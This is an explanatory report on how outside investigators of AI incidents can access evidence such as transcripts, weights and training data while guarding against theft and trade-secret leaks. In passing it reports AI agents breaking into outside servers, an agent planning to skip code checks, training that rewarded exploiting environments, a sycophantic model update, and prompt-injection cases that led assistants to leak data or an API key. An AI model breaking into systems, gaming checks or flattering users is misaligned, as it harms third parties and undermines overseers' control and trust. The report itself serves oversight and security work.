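# Keeping AI model weights and trade secrets secure during an incident investigation

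## What an investigator needs to see and why it is sensitive

An AI incident investigation examines what an AI system did when it caused, or nearly caused, serious harm, and why. The harm may be an injury, a financial loss, a leak of private data or a computer break-in. Developers investigate their own incidents and have the best view of the evidence, but they also have a stake in the answer. An incident investigator is a person or body outside the developer that tries to establish the same facts independently. It may be a regulator, a university group or a non-profit such as METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dealt with a case in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

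An AI system is built around a model, which consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can read the cause of an incident directly from these numbers, so an investigator has to piece it together from the model's behaviour, the logs and the history of its development. The developer's business depends on much of the same material. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Much of the other material is trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

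Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, found no standard mechanism for developers to disclose evidence to outside investigators, so the two sides have to settle the terms case by case. A developer that fears a leak will offer little evidence, and the investigator may then have to take the developer's word on the points that matter most.

### The evidence

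An investigation usually starts from the transcripts, which record each action and each tool's result in individual AI runs. They show the sequence of events and what reached the model from outside. In 2025 security researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant give away confidential data. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) could tell from public information roughly what had gone wrong, but not how or why the assistant had complied. For that they would have needed the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. Transcripts are sensitive because they can also give a thief users' private data, passwords and attack methods that work.

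A developer can also easily miss relevant transcripts when choosing which to share. Anthropic, an AI company, searched 141,000 transcripts for cases where its Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests, and missed one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company then widened the search to 481 million. An investigator who receives only the developer's selection won't see anything the developer missed, which is presumably why Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

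Some transcripts include the raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning. It can show where in a run a plan to break a rule first appears, and whether the reasoning mentions the rule at all. Ezell and colleagues cite a test of an OpenAI agent in which the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They add that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the action, so it needs support from other evidence. Raw reasoning is sensitive because a competitor could train a model to imitate it, and that model may acquire some of the original's ability without anyone stealing the weights. OpenAI let METR read raw reasoning in bulk but allowed no more than thirty snippets in the report, citing intellectual property.

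The fault may lie in the system configuration rather than the model. The configuration includes the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), the code that connects the model to its tools, the permissions, the safeguards and settings such as how random the outputs are. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that xAI attributed this to a change to the system prompt. An investigator who had the weights but not the prompt would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. Configuration is sensitive mainly because a description of the safeguards helps people get round them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that good safeguards are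 also a commercial asset because they make a model easier to sell.

Records show what happened once, but to find out why, an investigator will often want to run the model again with one thing changed, which requires the weights of the exact version involved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly instructed to use only one tool and disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared when the instructions also covered what to do if the tool did not work. The original transcript alone probably could not have shown whether the model was being deceptive. The weights are also what a thief would most want to steal, because they are the finished product of a training run and the thief can then train the safeguards out of the model. For the most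 advanced models, that run costs tens of millions of dollars, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Bucknall and colleagues.

Earlier checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, help show when a fault arose. If the investigator tests a series of checkpoints on the same situation and the misbehaviour first appears in the fifth, the cause is probably something the developer did between the fourth and the fifth. Some checkpoints predate safety training and will answer requests that the released model refuses, so an old checkpoint may be more useful than the current model to someone who wants help with an attack. A competitor could also learn from the series what each stage of training added.

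Knowing when a fault arose only helps if the investigator can see what went into that stage of training, which requires the training data and the reward records (the logs of which outputs earned a high score in training). In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesised, in a passage quoted by Ezell and colleagues, that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had caused the problem in combination. An outsider with only the finished model could hardly have worked that out. In the Hugging Face case, METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment came from OpenAI's own technical report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

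Developers guard this material partly because data that records human judgements is expensive to collect, and a rival who obtained it would save that expense. Datasets may also hold personal information that privacy law protects. Bucknall and colleagues mention a less respectable motive, that secrecy about training data can shield a developer from copyright claims.

Investigators interview staff to learn things that files don't record, such as why someone switched off a safeguard, which logs exist, and how an engineer chose the transcripts in the folder. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to understand how OpenAI had put its datasets together. Frank interviews can also easily reveal trade secrets, because an engineer has to describe a training method to explain what went wrong with it.

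### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An investigator who can run the model may still see very little of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms for how much of a model someone can see.

Black-box access means the investigator sees only the model's outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. The investigator can send the prompt from the incident a thousand times, with and without one suspicious sentence, and count how often the model misbehaves.

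With grey-box access, the investigator also sees some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. If an agent issued a forbidden command, these probabilities show whether the command was close to certain at that step or a one-in-a-thousand accident, so the investigator does not have to rerun the step thousands of times. The probabilities are sensitive because, as Charnock and colleagues note, an outsider can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

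White-box access lets the investigator inspect and change everything, including the weights. An investigator could look for the pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the model still breaks the rule. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that such techniques can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it, and that in large models the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

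The literature does not use these terms entirely consistently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply them to the whole body of evidence, so they count a company with full logs of an assistant it rents, but no view of the model's internals, as having grey-box access. In their invented example, an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has the weights and the training data, traces the behaviour to training examples that someone had tampered with. The firm has its logs and the assistant's reference documents, and can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator has only the outputs, so it can demonstrate a harmful pattern but cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in the material the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their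 scheme on a body of real investigations.

### Custody, access and know-how

Investigators have access to material when they can use it where someone else holds it, and custody when they hold a copy themselves. (This differs from the forensic term "chain of custody", which is the written record of who handled a piece of evidence.) How much of a system investigators can examine is separate from whether they have custody. One investigator may have white-box access in the developer's office without holding a copy of anything, while another may take home a full set of transcripts and never run the model.

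An investigator with custody of the model knows that the evidence will stay the same, just as a police laboratory can re-examine a hard disk it has seized. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that an investigator without the model has no such assurance, since the developer may update or retire it between the incident and the inquiry, possibly without telling anyone. They propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and context that produced it. Until something like that exists, an investigator who only has access to a model generally has to assume that it is the one that caused the damage. For the developer, custody creates a second place from which a thief can take the weights, and someone else controls the security there.

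Theft of weights and disclosure of know-how are separate dangers that need separate defences. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "model theft" and "capability reconstruction" as separate risks. Weights are a very large file, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. A thief who succeeds has a working model but may not know how to build the next one. Know-how may be one sentence about a training method, which a person can remember and repeat elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry tacit knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Blocking large file transfers does not prevent this, and a confidentiality agreement may deter a careless colleague but will not stop a hacker.

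### How an investigation differs from testing before release

Most of the published work on outside access concerns evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities, often before its release. Hurel and colleagues explicitly leave out regulators and law enforcement. Many of the proposals in this work also apply to investigations, but some do not fit them well.

An evaluator can usually describe a test in advance, so the developer can grant only the access it requires. Charnock and colleagues recommend this approach, known in security as the principle of least privilege. An investigator, however, does not yet know what questions to ask. A strange line in a transcript may lead to the reward records, and those to a checkpoint from months before, so a list of permitted files drawn up at the start is likely to be wrong within days.

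Evaluators and investigators are both short of time. Evaluators have to finish before a release date, and Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Investigators have to collect evidence before it is lost. The full text given to the model at the time of the incident, including retrieved documents, usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logged it, and logs expire. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they stored nothing. Weights and training data last far longer, but outsiders are least likely to get access to them. Even a generous timetable, such as the eight weeks in Anthropic's agreement with METR, which has an option to extend, is short for tracing a cause through all this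 material.

Unlike an evaluator, an investigator may not have a model to test. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. After the incident, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it (OpenAI, 2026). This is easy to defend as a security measure, but it meant that METR could not query the main model in the case.

The developer also has an interest in what the investigation finds. Developers want good results from pre-release tests too, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the temptation to show evaluators one version of a model and sell another. The stakes are higher after an incident, when the findings can lead to lawsuits and penalties, and the party with the most to lose usually holds the records. The investigator also faces pressure. METR acknowledged that it worried the investigation might discourage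 developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

Investigators need to keep their questions private for a different reason than evaluators do. Evaluators mainly want to prevent the developer from training the model on the test. An investigator's queries reveal which explanation the investigator suspects, and a developer that can read them has time to prepare an answer or remove evidence.

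### Four arrangements

Arrangements for protecting the material differ in who holds the weights, who owns the machine and who can see the investigator's questions.

- On-site inspection takes place at the developer's premises, on machines that the developer controls and with weights that stay in its hands. The developer can normally see what the investigator asks and opens.
- Under query-only access the investigator sends inputs from elsewhere to a model on the developer's machines and receives its outputs. The developer keeps the weights and, without some added protection, can log every question.
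- A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents should stay unreadable even to the machine's operator. The developer, the investigator or a third party may own the machine, and in principle the weights and the questions can meet inside it without either side seeing what the other brought.
- Under time-limited custody the investigator holds a copy of the weights for a fixed period, on a machine of its own, and must then delete or return it. The developer need not see any of the questions, and has to rely on the investigator to keep the copy safe and to give it up at the end.

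## How an investigator becomes a target for theft

Developers often restrict outside access because they worry about security, as Hurel and colleagues found in workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. The worry is greatest when an investigator asks for custody of the weights. The argument against custody makes five claims:

- Nobody can recall weights once a thief has them.
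- A second holder gives thieves a second way in.
- Investigators usually have weaker defences than developers.
- An investigator who works with several developers gathers several companies' secrets in one place.
- A public incident tells thieves who holds what.

The first two claims are hard to dispute, but the claim about weaker defences depends a lot on who the investigator and the thief are.

### Stolen weights cannot be recalled

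A developer can cancel a stolen API key, the code that lets a program use a model over the internet, and the thief loses access at once. But the developer can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights, because the thief runs the model on other machines. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the head of a study of weight theft at RAND, an American research institute. Nevo pointed out that the developer can no longer monitor a stolen model, and that running one is cheap, usually less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. A thief also needs some expertise and perhaps details of the architecture, but Nevo considers these minor compared with producing the weights.

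Nevo accepts that weights lose competitive value as newer models overtake them, though a theft could still save a rival years of work. Newer models do less to reduce the risk of misuse, since a model that can help with a terrible attack can still do so after its developer has built a better one. The model in an incident investigation has already done harm, or nearly done it, and may be a prototype that the developer never prepared for release. A rival can imitate a model from its answers alone (distillation), but would need the weights to have the model itself.

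### A second holder adds a second way in

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, one of which is to find an additional copy with weaker protection. A developer can lose the weights this way even if it does everything else right, so RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks came from copies that the developers had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These cases are only loosely comparable to an investigation,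 because Meta sent LLaMA to a wide circle of applicants and neither company guarded its model as closely as developers now guard their best ones.

Unauthorised users also went through a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later, somewhat different account of what looks like the same episode. In that account, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key, and could reach the model for about two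 weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could do because they had access to the model but not its weights.

An illustration with invented figures gives a sense of how two holders' risks combine. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of taking the weights from the developer, and a 10% chance of taking them from an investigator who keeps a copy all year (a shorter period would lower this). If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

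1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

which is almost three times the risk with the developer alone.

The two risks are probably not fully independent, since the same group may attack both holders, or both may use the same flawed software. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers hid a backdoor in one company's software updates, and 18,000 organisations installed it. But however the two risks are related, the combined figure in this example is between 10% and 15%. The estimate for the investigator matters far more. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the total would be about 6%, which many people would accept for the sake of a proper investigation. Any real estimate would involve a lot of guesswork, because so few thefts are public.

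### METR's two security incidents

METR, an organisation that investigates AI incidents, disclosed on 31 August that someone had stolen one of its API keys in March and that hackers had targeted it again in May (METR, 2026). Neither incident involved model weights, and METR believes the attackers took no sensitive data.

METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

- Published material, such as the transcripts and evaluation results on its website.
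- Generic model access, which covers unpublished results about public models and the API keys for those models.
- Sensitive model access, which covers the outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models that are unreleased or lack their usual safeguards.
- Highly sensitive information, such as a developer's architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

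Much of the evidence in an incident investigation would fall into the last two categories. METR keeps these behind internal barriers and makes the rest fairly easy for its researchers to use.

The March theft happened on the less protected side. A researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, using an app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the check, and for several days anyone on the internet could get in. METR suspects the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then got one of the agents to reveal its API key by prompting it.

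Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models and consumed credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't have to pay, but this also meant there was no bill that might have revealed the theft and no spending limit on the key. METR's own work helped hide the theft, because large evaluations use a lot of text and constantly produce odd error messages. After METR traced the usage to the server, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped the laptop and alerted the developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had got any further.

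In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. A shutdown like that in the middle of an eight-week investigation would also leave investigators less time to work.

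Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer let outsiders query a database, and a bug could give them access to unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only material about public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model data. The attackers probed the query function in passing and, as far as METR can tell, did not discover the bug. METR took the function down in the general shutdown, then restored it a few days later without noticing the problem. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

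METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems. Researchers need a security review before they put an app online, and METR has tightened its rules on using its credentials or data on outside machines. It also monitors its keys for unusual use and has added spending alerts where it can, shortened the life of its credentials, and shut down systems it no longer needed.

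Nearly all of this comes from METR, which showed its post to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. The Infosecurity Magazine article *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* retells METR's account and adds no independent evidence. The account is believable because its details embarrass METR, but outsiders can't easily check the assurance that nobody took sensitive data.

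According to METR, its barriers worked in March, when the thief got only a key to models that anyone can pay to use. In May, a loading error left some sensitive data outside the barriers, and METR learned of both the campaign and the bug from other people. METR had earned a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor checks the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date. Such a check would be unlikely to catch someone loading the wrong file months later.

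A mistake at another outside group had worse effects, though it did not involve theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three break-ins by Claude models to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment, which gave the models internet access.

### How well developers defend their own copies

Judging whether an investigator has weaker defences requires a common scale. In 2024, RAND proposed one that divides attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop most attacks from the corresponding category.

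| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, a log of who opened what |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
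| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Specialists were still working out its requirements in 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

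In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The article cites two people familiar with the matter, who placed both companies at or just below level 3. At that level, a developer can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Second-hand reports of anonymous sources are weak evidence, but Anthropic has said much the same publicly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* does not claim that the company's protections for weights would stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown hacking methods, and it says that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

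METR's post does not place METR on this scale. The March thief looks like the kind of opportunist SL2 should stop, but never got near METR's sensitive systems. Developers can certainly spend more than investigators on catching up. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, while METR was planning in the summer of 2026 to hire a full-time security engineer. It is therefore plausible that investigators are usually less well defended than developers, but the evidence is limited to a few cases and differences in budget, and the claim may not hold for a government body with experience of classified work.

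The risk added by an investigator's copy also depends on who the thief is. A criminal group that can't get past a developer at level 3 might succeed against an investigator at level 2, so a second copy would add danger. A top intelligence agency could probably take the weights from the developer anyway. If it had a 60% chance of doing so, a 10% chance of theft from the investigator would raise the total only to 64%, again assuming independence. An investigator's copy may therefore make the most difference with attackers slightly less capable than the hostile states developers often mention when they discuss weight theft.

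### Several companies' secrets in one place

METR has worked on incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so someone who broke into its systems might find material from two rivals. Holding model weights would make this problem much worse. Using the invented figures from before, suppose that three developers, each with a 5% yearly risk of theft, leave copies of their models with the same investigator. Without the investigator, the chance that thieves take all three models in a year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With the investigator, it is about 10%, because a single break-in can be enough. The true figure would probably be higher, since three models give thieves more reason to attack than one does.

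An investigator can reduce this risk by keeping each developer's material on its own machines, with its own staff and passwords, and by finishing with one company's model before accepting another's. But these precautions make it harder to compare incidents across companies, and such comparisons are one of the main advantages of having the same investigator look at several of them.

Bank supervisors have the same difficulty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, disclosed in February 2025 that intruders had got into its email system through an administrative account. In April it told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Press reports said that the intruders had accessed roughly 150,000 messages and that the intrusion began in 2023. Staff had discussed the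 banks in ordinary email, so the intruders did not need to break into the systems that held bank records. An investigator of AI incidents could likewise secure the model weights and still lose the transcripts and training details that its staff quote in messages and drafts.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly responded by limiting the information they shared with the OCC electronically, even though banks have a legal duty to cooperate with their supervisor. An investigator who depends on developers' goodwill could lose access to far more information, and the developers that stopped cooperating would probably include some whose data the thief never accessed.

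### An incident tells thieves where to look

Outsiders may not normally know which evaluator holds what, but after an incident the developer often tells them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and eight days later named METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, as outside assessors of its models' behaviour. Developers have good reason to publish the names, since people can hardly trust an investigator they can't identify, but a thief also learns whom to attack and roughly when. An investigator can at least keep secret where it stores the material and which staff can open it.

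The attacks on METR are weak evidence for this claim, because both came before OpenAI's announcement and METR was already well known for its work with frontier models. Chemical weapons inspection provides better evidence. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their hired car was carrying equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. At the time, the OPCW was dealing with the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England and an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Dutch authorities expelled the four men before they could get into the network. Russia described the visit as routine.

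The GRU presumably wanted to learn about, or interfere with, investigations in which Russia had a stake. The OPCW had nothing like model weights, which a thief could use directly. An AI investigator that holds a model's weights could attract attackers who want the model as well as those who want to know what the report will say. According to the Dutch authorities, the four officers also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory did analysis for the OPCW. If an AI investigator sends a model to a specialist laboratory, the laboratory becomes a third holder and the risk of theft rises again.

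### How long the weights take to leave

Model weights are easier to guard because they are large and take time to copy out. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills a 2-terabyte file. At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many office connections reach, the transfer would take about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days.

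The limit only helps if it covers every way data can leave and if somebody investigates unusual traffic during those months. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the machine's ports and the door of the room matter as much as the network. A thief can also compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which would cut the transfer time to about 46 days.

A thief could copy out a 10-megabyte folder of training notes in only 80 seconds, even at the slower speed. A later RAND report calls algorithmic insights (ideas that make training work better) harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely within a company.

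RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits of this kind in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic adopted egress limits anyway, as part of the measures in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Disruption is a bigger concern for a developer, whose models have to send answers to millions of customers, than for an investigator, who has no customers. A connection of one megabit per second can carry about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, far more than an investigation team can read. A strict limit would therefore cause an investigator little disruption, provided that the team analysed the model's internal values, which take up much more space than text, on the machine that held the weights.

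### When the developer is the weaker point

An investigator's copy could in principle be safer than the developer's. In 2024 RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its plan for SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them to serve customers. An investigator doesn't serve customers, so it could keep its only copy in a room with no outside connection. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing from more providers, some of which have less mature security than others.

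An investigator can also give fewer people access. Nevo doubts that the head of any leading developer has 50 employees they could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even if there were 50 such people, and each could copy the weights and decided independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a team of five, it would be about 90%. Some of RAND's experts wanted developers to authorise access for only a few tens of people at most, but others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. An investigation team could be smaller than that from the start.

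Developers have had security lapses too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. A typical investigator still has weaker defences. A guarded room with enough hardware to run a trillion-weight model would probably cost more than most non-profits can afford, and a small organisation would have to maintain strict security for as long as it held the copy. But investigators' defences are weaker largely because they lack money and practice, which governments or developers could help to provide.

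A developer with something to hide can also cite security as its reason for refusing an investigator custody of the weights, and an outsider can't distinguish this from a sincere fear of theft. The developer's treatment of its business partners can help show which it is. RAND includes on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines, among the main settings in which developers need to protect their weights. A developer that already lets a customer do this has accepted a second holder for commercial reasons, and should be able to name the safeguards that the customer has and the investigator lacks. If the investigator then puts those safeguards in place and the developer still refuses, the fear of theft is probably not the whole explanation.

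What the developer offers instead of a copy also matters. The danger of a second copy does not justify stopping an investigator from examining the weights on the developer's own machines.

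## Trade secrets and the right to redact the report

An investigator with good security against theft can still disclose a developer's trade secrets. Staff may accidentally reveal one in conversation, or leave for a rival and take what they know with them. If the investigator is a public body, outsiders may be able to get its files under a freedom of information law. Most investigators also publish a report, which the developer's competitors will read closely.

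In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). One of them said the two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

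Smaller leaks are harder to prevent. In its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns staff about meeting names on the screen outside a conference room, poor soundproofing and bets on prediction markets. It also tells them not to confirm that they *lack* access to something. If staff deny having access to some models, a "no comment" about another reveals that they have access to it.

### What counts as a trade secret

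Under US federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. EU law has much the same test. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival that works out a training method by studying a model's answers generally does not infringe the trade secret, though it may break the developer's terms of service.

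Weights and training methods easily fit the definition of a trade secret. An email in which a manager dismisses a warning fits it badly, because competitors could do little with the email and the harm to the developer would come from customers and courts finding out. A lot of incident evidence falls between these two cases. American law can also protect "negative know-how", the knowledge that something does not work, because it would save a rival time and money. The discovery that a certain reward scheme taught agents to cheat could be both negative know-how and the main safety lesson of the incident.

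A trade secret can keep its legal protection after the owner shares it if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential, which is why companies can share secrets with their employees and suppliers. If the owner tells someone who has no such duty, the owner loses the property right, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A developer that hands over training records before the investigator has agreed to keep them confidential could lose that protection, even if the investigator never tells anyone.

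If an investigator breaches the duty of confidentiality, the developer can sue the investigator, as well as any rival that knew or should have known where the information came from. But once the whole industry knows a trade secret, the secret loses its legal protection, however it got out. A court can award damages, but an investigator that is a small non-profit could hardly pay for what a leading developer had lost.

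An investigator's staff still have this duty after they change jobs, and a developer can forbid them to use what they learned, but it can't easily stop them from joining a rival. Federal law doesn't let a court bar someone from a job merely because of what they know, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

### The duties of an official investigator

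The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers federal officers, employees and a few other listed groups. An outside laboratory that helps a government investigator would normally have to sign a contract as well.

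The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information it obtained from a company. For decades, courts commonly asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential, so a careful developer would ask for one in writing.

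Exemption 4 covers more than trade secrets. It may cover the email about the dismissed warning if a court accepts that the email is commercial. The investigator's own findings have less protection because the agency did not obtain them from the company. The agency can still withhold passages that would reveal what the company supplied.

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government itself may owe compensation if it discloses them. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected when Congress changed the law in 1978 to allow the disclosure of such data. The outcome depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required payment. Monsanto had no such claim for data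 submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the government might disclose the data and submitted it anyway in return for registration.

A government that wants to publish incident evidence should therefore announce the rule before it collects any. It is unclear how well this would work for AI, because a pesticide maker receives a registration in exchange for its data, while a developer needs no general federal licence to sell a model. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette ingredients. The lead opinion reasoned that permission to keep selling cigarettes was not a benefit comparable to a pesticide registration.

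Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, more freedom to publish. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the US Code, the Board may disclose trade secret information in four situations:

- Another federal body requests it for official use.
- A congressional committee with responsibility for the subject requests it.
- A court needs it and orders safeguards for its confidentiality.
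- The public needs it for the protection of health and safety.

Before disclosing the information to the public, the Board has to notify the company and hear its objections, unless the delay would endanger people. The company can't veto the disclosure, but the Board must make it in a way designed to preserve the information's confidentiality, so it can't just publish the whole file.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act binds the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert appointed by the Commission. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities must have adequate cybersecurity, may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must delete it once they no longer need it. The necessity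 rule is hard to apply when an investigator does not yet know which records matter, and early deletion would make it harder to re-examine a disputed finding.

### The contracts of a private investigator

Freedom of information law does not apply to a private investigator such as METR, and the Trade Secrets Act normally doesn't either. The investigator's duties come mainly from general trade secret law and from its contract with the developer. The contract can give the developer power over the final text, which none of the official rules above gives a company.

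METR also has internal rules to help it keep its promises. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who work on that model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers, and METR advises them against saying, for example, that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. As a result, the outsiders who know most about a developer are less free to discuss it than ordinary critics are.

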